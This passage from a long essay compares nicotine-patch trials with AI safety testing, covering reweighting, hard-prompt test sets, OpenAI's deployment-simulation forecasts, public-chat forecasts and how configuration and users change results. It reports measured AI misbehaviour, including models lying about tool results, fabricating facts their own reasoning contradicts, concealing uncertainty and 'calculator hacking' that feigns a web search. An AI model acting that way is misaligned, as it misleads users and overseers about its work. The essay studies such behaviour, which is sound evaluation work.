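| 0 to 3 | 14.9% | 26.1% | 11.2 | 1.75 |
| 4 to 6 | 9.3% | 16.0% | 6.7 | 1.72 |
| 7 to 10 | 7.0% | 11.6% | 4.6 | 1.66 |

For simplicity, suppose a trial draws half its participants from the top row and half from the bottom row. The gain is 0.5 × 11.2 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 7.9 points. Now suppose that 20% of the people who buy patches in shops are in the less dependent group and 80% are in the more dependent one. Their gain is 0.2 × 11.2 + 0.8 × 4.6 = 5.9 points. The benefit is a quarter smaller, although the patch works as well within each group as it did in the trial. The risk ratio falls only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.69.

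A quarter is far too little to explain the English survey's result for over-the-counter NRT, which corresponded to 0.3 extra quitters per 100. In the EAGLES breakdown by demographic and smoking characteristics, the smallest gain for any group was 3.9 points, at the American sites. Even if every over-the-counter customer resembled that group, most of the apparent gap would remain.

West and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the patch's relative effect depended on any characteristic they recorded, including psychiatric history and earlier use of NRT. Smokers who had already tried NRT were less likely to quit, but the patch raised their odds of quitting by about as much as it did for first-time users. That is reassuring for people who try NRT again after a failed attempt. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the trial was too small to detect such differences reliably.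 Some of the researchers also worked for Pfizer, which makes varenicline.

EAGLES participants had to smoke at least 10 cigarettes a day, and any psychiatric conditions had to be stable. They had also sought help, which most smokers who quit successfully never do. *How we study quitting smoking* treats seeking help as the most important difference between trial participants and other smokers, because matching the two groups on age, dependence and smoking history does not remove it. If people who seek help also benefit more from NRT, perhaps because they use it more carefully, the figures above would not show it.

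### The assumptions behind reweighting

That last problem is an example of a failed assumption. Two computer scientists, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), try to make such assumptions explicit in *External Validity*. They complain that most writing on whether results carry over to new settings consists of "threats", or lists of what might go wrong. They want researchers to state "licensing assumptions" instead, the conditions under which a result does carry over. They suspect that researchers prefer to name threats because it looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites criticism.

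The most demanding assumption in reweighting NRT results is that each group responds to NRT in practice as it did in the trial. If smokers are grouped by dependence score, for example, volunteers and shoppers with the same score must not differ in other ways that change how much NRT helps. The trial must also include every group that uses NRT in practice. If it admitted nobody with current depression, no weights can recover the effect on depressed smokers. Finally, researchers need to know each group's share of NRT users in practice, which usually means surveying buyers.

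Pearl and Bareinboim express such assumptions in a selection diagram, where arrows show what causes what and marks show where two populations may differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the marks as standing for unobserved factors that could cause the differences. Reweighting by dependence gives the right answer if the only mark is on dependence, but fails if there is also a mark on quitting itself because something about life outside the trial changes how NRT works. Formal rules then determine whether another combination of data would work or no transfer is possible.

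Some statisticians think this overstates the novelty. *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review on a statistics blog, objects to the suggestion that differences between populations had seemed hopeless before. Statisticians already had several methods for the problem, including poststratification, which is another name for reweighting. The objection is fair about the arithmetic, but the diagrams still help in deciding whether the arithmetic applies, which is the harder question for both NRT and AI.

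### Prompts chosen because they are hard

AI testers seldom try to make their prompts representative. According to Williams and colleagues, companies generally use a mixture of handwritten prompts, synthetic prompts, and real prompts chosen because they were difficult, severe or adversarial. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, but the resulting harm rate has no fixed relationship to the rate in real use.

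OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests show how large the difference can be. They consist of real users' prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. The table compares GPT-5.4's results on these tests with the share of its replies that automated graders flagged in ordinary ChatGPT use.

| Type of content | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Flagged in ordinary use | First figure divided by second |
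|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | about 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% | 0 |

Anyone who took the test results as forecasts would have greatly overestimated the first four rates and concluded that the last two problems had disappeared. The tests also rank the problems in the wrong order, with violence more than twice as common as sexual content when it is about an eighth as common in actual use.

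The reweighting formula shows that selection matters much more in AI safety evaluations than in nicotine trials. For an AI model, e is the harm rate for a type of request. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of hostile requests and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and 1 request in 1,000 is hostile. The harm rate in use is 0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0.01%, or about 0.02%. A test in which 90% of the prompts are hostile gives a rate of 9%, which is 450 times as high. In EAGLES, the gain from the patch was about two and a half times as large in the least dependent group as in the most dependent one. In this example, the harm rate is a thousand times as high for hostile requests as for ordinary ones, so the result depends almost entirely on the mixture of requests.

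Reweighting a set of hard prompts is not a practical remedy. A developer would need to know how often each type of request occurs and would need prompts that are typical of each type. Prompts that testers collected because a model had failed on them are atypical by design.

Choosing prompts this way can also distort comparisons between models. Imagine that an old and a new model each mishandle 1% of requests, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model does terribly and the new one fails only about 1% of the time, so the developer sees a large improvement that isn't real. Real models share many weaknesses, which reduces the distortion, but it still favours the newer model, as people who distrust AI evaluations suspect.

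### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation avoids the problem by drawing test cases at random from real use. Each type of request then appears about as often as users send it, and nobody has to define the types or estimate their shares. Williams and colleagues carry it out in five steps.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a model that is already in use. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
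2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, they fix the instructions for an automated grader and count how many replies it flags. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

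The method covers only one reply at a time, and any earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. As the previous section showed, the new model is also much less likely to treat a replayed conversation as a test.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4. They made the forecasts for earlier releases retrospectively.

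OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, but the team registered two sets. It registered the first on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the second on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After looking, the team found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, one of them a typing error that had made deployment simulation look better than it was.

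The table shows how these changes affected the p-values in the main statistical tests, where a low value favours deployment simulation over its rival.

| Set of forecasts | Against last release's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised without sight of the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the two mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

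The last figure is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Registration was still worthwhile, because without it readers could not have known that the evidence against Challenging Prompts ranged from weak to strong depending on the version.

### How accurate the forecasts were

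The simplest prediction for a developer deciding whether to release a model is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the rate of a forbidden-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

Those percentages make the new method look slightly better than it is. Three of the six failures for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe answers in the test. Challenging Prompts predicted a direction in the other 10 cases and was right in 7. Among the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. A developer can't know before a release which changes will be large, so it can't tell which forecasts to trust.

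Predicting the actual rate is harder. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a log scale, where 1 would put every point on a rising straight line. But the rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so any method that predicts that extremism is rare and invented facts are common will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing the rates from the previous release, GPT-5.2.

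The formal comparison leads to the same conclusion. Deployment simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The table gives examples, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Observed divided by forecast |
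|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The method did best at forecasting how often the model would lie about tools. That rate more than tripled between releases, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. For fabricated facts, which the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate rose.

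The worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have caught it before that release. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so most forecasts were far better, but a developer relying on them would still have to allow for an occasional very large miss.

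### Separating a poor imitation from changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different requests. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from after its own release. That gives three rates, which fit together like this:

forecast / observed = (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / observed)

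The forecast is the rate found by replaying old traffic. Dividing it by the rate from replaying new traffic measures the effect of changed traffic, because the model and the environment stay the same and only the conversations change. Dividing the new-traffic replay rate by the observed rate measures the effect of the environment, because the model and the source of the conversations stay the same. Suppose the forecast is 30 per 100,000, the replay on new traffic gives 60 and the observed rate is 40. The two ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, and their product, 0.75, is the ratio of the forecast to the observed rate. The forecast is only a quarter too low because two larger errors partly cancel.

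For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect imitation of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since replaced it. In NRT terms, changed traffic and a poor imitation of the product both belong to the difference of conditions, T − F. Changed traffic is like having different smokers, and a poor imitation is like giving the trial's participants a slightly different patch.

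A developer can replay a model on its own traffic only after release. But the developer can replay the model already in use on its traffic and measure how much the environment distorts each rate before forecasting the next model's rates.

Imitating the product is hardest for agents, which edit files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool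 responses and read-only versions of network services.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Full deployment simulation requires recent private conversations, which only the developer has, so only the developer can run it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead uses WildChat, a dataset anyone can download. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. Like participants in a smoking trial, these people volunteered, and they may have withheld their more sensitive questions.

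The forecasts were weaker but still informative. On the three releases that Williams and colleagues studied, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other study, which covered five models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. With an error that large, the forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 could be as low as about 1 or as high as about 110.

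WildChat's forecasts were least accurate for the behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have no more than two user messages, so they contain little that resembles a long task with tools. This violates the second assumption behind reweighting. A kind of use that is missing from the test data cannot contribute to the forecast, however common it is in practice.

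Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and many deception graders rely on it. Removing the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging the answers. For the 11 models that also appeared in a comparison based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two rankings almost matched. This is surprising because Petri is designed to test for serious misbehaviour, while WildChat is full of ordinary chat. Perhaps models that behave well in everyday use also behave well under pressure, or perhaps Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation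 is right. If it is the second, a test made of extreme scenarios may provide less information about extreme behaviour than it appears to. They also acknowledge that their judge may have favoured other OpenAI models.

### Errors in the measured rate of harm

These comparisons all treat the rate observed after release as the true rate, but it is also an estimate. It serves as F*, as the smoking surveys do for NRT.

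GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, graded the replies from both before and after release. The researchers had validated the graders in earlier work, but even a very good grader can mislead when harmful replies are this rare. Suppose that 5 replies in 100,000 are harmful and the grader catches them all, but also wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000. It will report about 15 in 100,000, two thirds of them false alarms. False alarms are likely to be about as common in the simulation as in real use, so they make the forecast look more accurate. If the true rate doubled to 10, the reported rate would rise only from 15 to 20. Harms that the grader misses lower both rates (see the discussion of frozen forecasts).

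The measured conversations also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, coding sessions in Codex, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. They also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to improve its models with their data. Someone planning a crime might well use a temporary chat or refuse that permission, though nobody has published figures on this. Because the forecasts and the outcomes omit the same traffic, close agreement between them is no evidence about harm in that traffic.

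OpenAI is counting bad replies rather than estimating what a treatment caused, so confounding by indication, the main worry about the smoking surveys, has no direct equivalent here. The main doubts are about which bad replies the graders miss and whose conversations they grade.

### The size and direction of the gap

In the conversations that OpenAI measured, GPT-5.4 behaved somewhat worse than the simulation predicted. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and 1 was exact. This is weak evidence of a general tendency, because coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The published rates add up to 1,222 flagged incidents per 100,000 replies in the forecast and 1,444 in use, counting a reply twice if it fell into two categories, so the forecast total was about 15% too low. The total for GPT-5.2 was 1,206, so the simulation missed most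 of the 20% rise between the two models.

The forecasts for forbidden content erred further in the same direction, with 18 of 27 too low and 8 too high across three releases. The harassment forecasts were too low every time, by a factor of between 1.7 and 1.9. Because this error is so regular, the developer could correct the next harassment forecast by multiplying it by about 1.8. The regularity also means that part of the gap comes from a fault in the method rather than from new user behavior.

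A shortfall of 222 incidents in 100,000 replies is small compared with the errors that hard prompts produce. It is also proportionally much smaller than the nicotine gap, where the survey estimate for over-the-counter NRT showed almost none of the benefit found in trials. But ChatGPT's users send enormous numbers of messages, and this shortfall would mean 2,220 unexpected incidents in every million replies, mostly invented facts and similar everyday deceptions. For the forbidden content that safety tests usually concentrate on, the shortfall was 90 incidents in 100,000, against a forecast of 222.

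## Use without the support present in the test

Even when trial participants resemble the smokers who buy NRT, they typically get free NRT, instructions and repeated contact with staff, while someone who buys patches in a supermarket usually gets no advice. Similarly, AI developers test a model with particular instructions, filters and tools, any of which may be different or missing when people use it.

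### What trials supply and shops don't

Trials of over-the-counter NRT should come closest to ordinary shopping. *Over-the-counter nicotine replacement therapy* (Walsh, 2008) reviewed 12 such studies, four of which compared NRT with a placebo. The participants were heavy smokers, averaging 25 cigarettes a day. But they got NRT free and had an average of 7.6 personal contacts with staff.

According to *How we study quitting smoking*, trials increasingly pay people to take part, which gives them a reason to finish the course, whereas the cost of NRT may lead a buyer to stop. Even customers who ask a pharmacist don't get much help. In a survey of 700 pharmacies in New South Wales, pharmacists claimed to spend an average of five minutes discussing stop-smoking medicines with a smoker. This could be a problem because NRT's effect, unlike a painkiller's, is slow and often imperceptible, so a buyer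 who doesn't know what to expect may decide after a few days that it isn't working.

### How many people stop early

Most people who use stop-smoking medicines stop taking them early. Balmford and colleagues (2011), whose survey Simon Chapman describes in the same chapter, questioned 1,219 smokers and recent quitters in four countries who had used one of these medicines in the past year. Of the NRT users, 71.4% stopped too soon, as did 76.3% of those who got it without a prescription. Of those who used the prescription drugs bupropion and varenicline, 59.6% stopped too soon.

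Trial participants are more likely than other users to follow the instructions for nicotine replacement therapy. In *Evaluating level of adherence to nicotine replacement therapy*, Mersha, Eftekhari and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 studies of this adherence and found that 61% of people in randomised trials were adherent, compared with 26% in studies of the general population. *Predictors of Adherence to Smoking Cessation Medications among Current and Ex-Smokers*, a national survey in Australia, found a similar rate of 28.4% for stop-smoking medicines in general.

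Part of the difference comes from how researchers defined adherence. The table shows some of the definitions in the studies that Mersha and colleagues reviewed.

| Study | Who counted as adherent | Share adherent |
|---|---|---|
| US patch trial | Wore a patch on at least 20 of the first 21 days | 68% |
| Syrian patch trial | Wore a patch every day in at least 5 of 6 weeks | 68% |
| Swiss inhalator trial | Used it every day, at week 6 | 60% |
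| Balmford and colleagues' survey | Used NRT for 8 weeks | 29% |
| Canadian study | Used the full 10 weeks' supply | 20% |
| Chinese study | Used NRT daily for at least 4 weeks | 16% |

The trials mostly measured whether people had used NRT for three to six weeks, while two of the other three studies measured whether they had used it for eight weeks or more. Adherence falls over time even within a trial. In the Swiss study, daily use of the inhalator dropped from 60% at six weeks to 46% at four months. But the Chinese study had a lenient definition of adherence and the lowest adherence, so definitions can't fully explain the differences between studies.

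Varenicline allows a fairer comparison because the trial and real-world figures cover the same 12-week course. In two trials that Chapman cites, 69% and 76% of participants completed it. Among Australians with subsidised prescriptions, between 44% and 50% never started the last eight weeks, so at most 50% to 56% could have finished. People are less persistent outside trials, but the difference may be smaller than the gap between 61% and 26%.

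### How much poor use could explain

Mersha and colleagues found that adherent users had about twice the odds of quitting (odds ratio 2.17, confidence interval 1.34 to 3.51). But relapse causes poor adherence as well as resulting from it, because a smoker who relapses in the first week has little reason to keep wearing patches. The result therefore doesn't mean that finishing the course doubles anyone's odds.

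Randomised trials can avoid this problem by giving some people extra help with using their medicine. *Interventions to increase adherence to medications for tobacco dependence* (Hollands, Naughton and colleagues, 2019) pooled ten such trials, seven of them on NRT. The extra help increased the amount of medicine people took only slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The risk ratio for long-term quitting was 1.16, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.40. Because use hardly changed, these trials can't show what would happen if shoppers used NRT as well as trial participants do. Everyone in the trials was also already getting ordinary counselling.

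If NRT helps only people who use it as instructed, and the adherence figures of 61% and 26% are right, the benefit in ordinary use would be roughly 43% (26/61) of the benefit in trials. The trial estimates of 3 to 5.5 extra quitters per 100 would fall to between 1.3 and 2.3. This probably exaggerates the loss, because an incomplete course can still help. The Canadian trial that posted patches to smokers supplied only five weeks' worth and still found a benefit.

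Early stopping is a weaker explanation for the difference between prescribed and over-the-counter NRT in the English survey. If half of Balmford's NRT users had no prescription, about 33.5% of people with a prescription finished the course, compared with 23.7% of people without one. If the benefit were proportional to those shares, the survey's 3 extra quitters per 100 for prescribed NRT would imply about 2 for over-the-counter NRT, but the survey's figure was 0.3. Buyers may also use too little nicotine each day, or the survey may understate the benefit for the reasons given earlier, such as leftover confounding.

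### Why the relative effect can stay the same

The Cochrane review *Nicotine replacement therapy versus control for smoking cessation* found that the relative effect of NRT hardly depends on how much extra support people get. This finding and the points above can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because support can help a smoker in two ways. Advice on coping with temptation helps people whether their patch is real or a placebo, so it raises the quit rate in both groups without changing the risk ratio. Help with using the product mainly benefits people whose patch contains nicotine, so it should raise the ratio.

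*Additional behavioural support as an adjunct to pharmacotherapy for smoking cessation* (Hartmann-Boyce, Hong and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 trials in which everyone was offered a stop-smoking medicine and some people got more counselling than others. The extra counselling raised the number of quitters from 171 to 197 per 1,000, a risk ratio of 1.15. The risk ratio was similar, at 1.20, in the eight trials where the comparison group got no counselling.

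Suppose all these people used NRT and it multiplied their quit rate by 1.55. Without NRT, about 110 per 1,000 would have quit with less counselling and 127 with more. NRT therefore adds about 61 quitters per 1,000 with less counselling and 70 with more, a difference of 9. The apparent gap for over-the-counter NRT is 30 to 50 per 1,000, so a lack of counselling can explain only a small part of it.

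A lack of help with using the product could explain more of the gap, and Cochrane's comparison might not show it. Suppose 60% of people use NRT properly in every trial, whether they have two sessions with a counsellor or ten, because every trial provides free patches, instructions and follow-up. The risk ratio would then be the same in every trial. If only 25% of people who buy NRT in shops use it properly, the ratio would be lower for them, but comparing the trials with each other would not show this.

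Trials described as offering little support may also provide more than their labels suggest. *Variability and effectiveness of comparator group interventions in smoking cessation trials* reviews 104 control groups in trials of counselling. These groups received 0 to 45 distinct behaviour-change techniques, with an average of 16. Support varied widely even among groups with the same label, such as "usual care" or "brief advice".

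### When supply changes the ranking

Getting a medicine can itself be an obstacle. McEwen and West (2009), in *Do implementation issues influence the effectiveness of medications?*, studied 2,626 people who set a quit date with two stop-smoking services in London between 2001 and 2003. Clients chose between NRT and bupropion, and the services offered the same six weekly sessions with either. After three to four weeks, breath tests confirmed that 42% of those using NRT had stopped smoking, compared with 34% on bupropion.

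Trials had suggested that bupropion was more effective than NRT. Against a placebo, the odds ratio for quitting was 1.94 for bupropion and 1.77 for NRT, and bupropion also did slightly better in three trials that compared the two directly.

McEwen and West think the most plausible explanation is how people got each medicine. NRT users received a voucher for a pharmacy or, later, a letter recommending a prescription that they could usually collect without seeing a doctor. They started using it on the day they quit. Bupropion users had to book and attend a doctor's appointment, and then take the drug for 8 to 14 days before quitting. Since the first session was often only one or two weeks before the quit date, many of them probably started too late.

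Smokers chose their own medicine, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The differences that McEwen and West recorded don't obviously explain the result. Both groups were about equally dependent on nicotine, and bupropion users more often attended group sessions, which had higher success rates. After adjustment for several such factors, NRT users still had 1.40 times the odds of success. But newspapers had reported deaths among bupropion users in early 2001, which may have made people less willing to keep taking it. Both researchers had received funding from makers of stop-smoking medicines.

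The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the trials had shown little clear difference between the two drugs. In direct comparisons, bupropion's odds ratio against NRT was 1.34, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.56. The low end of that interval is equivalent to an advantage for NRT of about 1.4, the same as in London. When two products perform almost equally well in trials, a small difference in convenience can determine which works better in practice.

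### What surrounds an AI model

A company that runs its own chatbot controls most of what surrounds the model. It writes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. It also chooses the tools the model can use, the filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and the monitoring for misuse.

Other businesses can buy access to the same model, write their own system prompt and connect the model to their own databases and software. Some can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run it without filters or monitoring.

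These changes can matter far more than a lack of counselling does for NRT, since someone who uses NRT badly can at worst lose its whole benefit. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of hostile requests, and a separate filter blocks 95% of those answers. With the filter, 5 hostile requests in 10,000 get a harmful answer. If a customer removes the filter, 100 do, which is 20 times as many.

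A released product may also be safer than the version tested, because developers often test what a model can do before adding safeguards. When the configuration changes after a test, the result may overstate or understate the product's risk, depending on which safeguards were on during the test.

### Measured effects of changing the configuration

Changing only the software around a model can change how often it misbehaves. An imperfect imitation of the real product caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4.

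The instructions testers give an AI system can alter its results. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a test of how much harm AI systems' medical recommendations could cause. The researchers gave the systems a standard introductory prompt, but many of the specialised medical products seemed to do better without it. These products search medical sources before answering, and probably already had carefully written system prompts. Giving every system the same instructions can therefore mean testing a product in a form that no customer uses.

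According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model's access to tools can significantly change the results of red-teaming, as can the number of rounds of attack and the instructions the attackers receive. A red-team result for a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same model is once a customer has connected it to email and a payment system.

Fine-tuning is harder to check because the usual tests may miss its effects. If a business had fine-tuned a model to sound warm, as in the study Bengio and colleagues cite, and then repeated the usual benchmarks, it would have found little wrong.

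Developers also keep changing their models after release, whereas the nicotine patch on sale is the same one that went through the trial. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which describes a way of testing medical models, warns that safety and patterns of failure may change with updates, retraining or a new setting, and recommends repeated testing.

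Customers can also use a model in ways its developer never considered. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* compares this to off-label prescribing, in which doctors prescribe a drug for a purpose regulators have not approved. Such uses are nearly impossible to anticipate before release, so testing has to continue afterwards.

### How users change the result

An unchanged model can produce worse results than it did in testing because of how people use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose one of five actions ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind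 that choice.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
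| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the models' success rate fell by a little over a quarter when they had to get their information from a participant. About half of the remaining successes in the conversation did not carry through to the participant's final answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant later mentioned further symptoms in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

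Participants also had trouble recognising good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%. A correct suggestion doesn't help if the user ignores it, just as a nicotine patch doesn't help if the smoker never puts it on.

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using chatbots, so using a chatbot made people less likely to do so. The models alone chose the correct next step in 56.3% of cases. People using them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

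The usual tests would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. When AI models played the patients instead, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Deployment simulation avoids part of this problem because it uses messages that real people wrote. But it stops at the model's next reply, so it can't measure what the person does with the advice.

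Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and current models are much more capable. A newer model might ask better questions or commit more clearly to one answer, which would reduce both losses. Or it might improve only when working alone, which would widen the gap. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. The 34.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate for today's chatbots, but the reasons for the failures are not specific to old models. Bean and colleagues also cite studies in which radiologists and other doctors working with AI did worse than the AI alone, so medical training doesn't remove the problem.

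For dangerous requests, a test of what the model knows may overstate how much the model helps a would-be criminal with little training, because of the same losses.

### A test with 307,000 calls

Hippocratic AI, which makes AI systems for healthcare, ran a much larger test. In *A New Realm of AI Safety & Validation* (2025), the company's chief medical officer, Meenesh Bhimani, puts the total at 307,038 calls.

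The real calls came from licensed clinicians rather than ordinary patients. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* reports that the company recruited 6,234 of them, nearly all nurses, with an average of 11.5 years' experience. They talked to a system designed for patient education, follow-up calls and administration rather than diagnosis, and flagged any errors. Nurses at the company reviewed the flagged errors, and doctors settled the difficult cases. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in an early version to 96.79%, 98.75% and finally 99.38% in the next three versions.

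This is good evidence that the system improved, and that a safety result for one version can be badly wrong for another. It is weaker evidence about patients, because a nurse knows which symptoms matter, is likely to mention them, and can recognise bad advice. Bean's participants found both mentioning the right symptoms and recognising bad advice difficult. The 99.38% also describes the system's advice, not what a patient understood or did afterwards, so its closest equivalent in Bean's study is the 94.9% that the models averaged on their own.

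*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes what appears to be the same evaluation and treats it as evidence that thorough testing before release can ensure safety in healthcare. That goes too far, because the evaluation used staff in place of patients. Walsh's trials did test smokers, though they gave them more contact with staff than a shopper would have.

### Testing a package and supplying a component

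In both fields, part of the gap exists because researchers test a package and people use only one component of it. Smokers buy the patch without the appointments, and businesses buy the model without the developer's filters. The medical chatbots suggest that in both fields a product can also work as designed and still fail because people don't use it well.

The comparison is weaker on what the test measures. An NRT trial has a placebo group, so its relative effect can hold even without most of the support. An AI harm rate usually describes the model, instructions, filters and tools together, and nobody can tell from that rate alone how much each contributes to safety.

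Testers could check whether removing the filter has the same effect in every configuration by borrowing the design of the Oregon quitline trial, which combined the offer of free NRT with three levels of counselling. They would run the same prompts in every combination of three settings: with or without the filter, with the developer's system prompt or a typical customer's, and with or without tools. These eight runs would cost far less than recruiting thousands of smokers. If removing the filter always multiplied the harm rate by about the same amount, developers could estimate the risk of configurations they hadn't tested, much as Cochrane's constant ratio allows a rough forecast for groups of smokers with different quit rates. If the effect depended on the tools or the system prompt, they would have to test each important combination.

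A developer can't test every way customers might fine-tune a model, but it can restrict what they can change or require them to repeat the safety tests afterward. Neither option works once the weights are public, so the harm rate without any filters is the one that matters for those models.

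## Short follow-up and rare failures

A test with the right participants, product and conditions can still end too soon. NRT trials usually stop counting quitters at six or twelve months, although smokers hope to quit for good. AI developers test a model for days or weeks, but people then use it for months. Developers may also miss failures that happen only once in several million conversations.

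### Relapse after the first year

*Nicotine replacement therapy for long-term smoking cessation* (Etter and Stapleton, 2006) pooled the randomised trials of NRT that had followed people for more than a year. The 12 trials it found all had a placebo group. They included 4,792 participants in total, and their final follow-ups took place two to eight years after treatment began.

Of the people who had quit at one year, 30% (confidence interval 23.5% to 37.5%) were smoking again by the final follow-up. The relapse rate was about the same after NRT as after a placebo. The odds ratio in favour of NRT was 1.99 at the final follow-up and showed no sign of depending on how long the trial had lasted. But the number of extra ex-smokers per 100 people fell from 10.7 at one year to 7.2 at an average of 4.3 years.

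The ratio can hold steady while the benefit shrinks because relapse multiplies both groups by the same number. If q₁ and q₀ are the early quit rates with NRT and placebo, and a share s of quitters in each group stay off cigarettes, then

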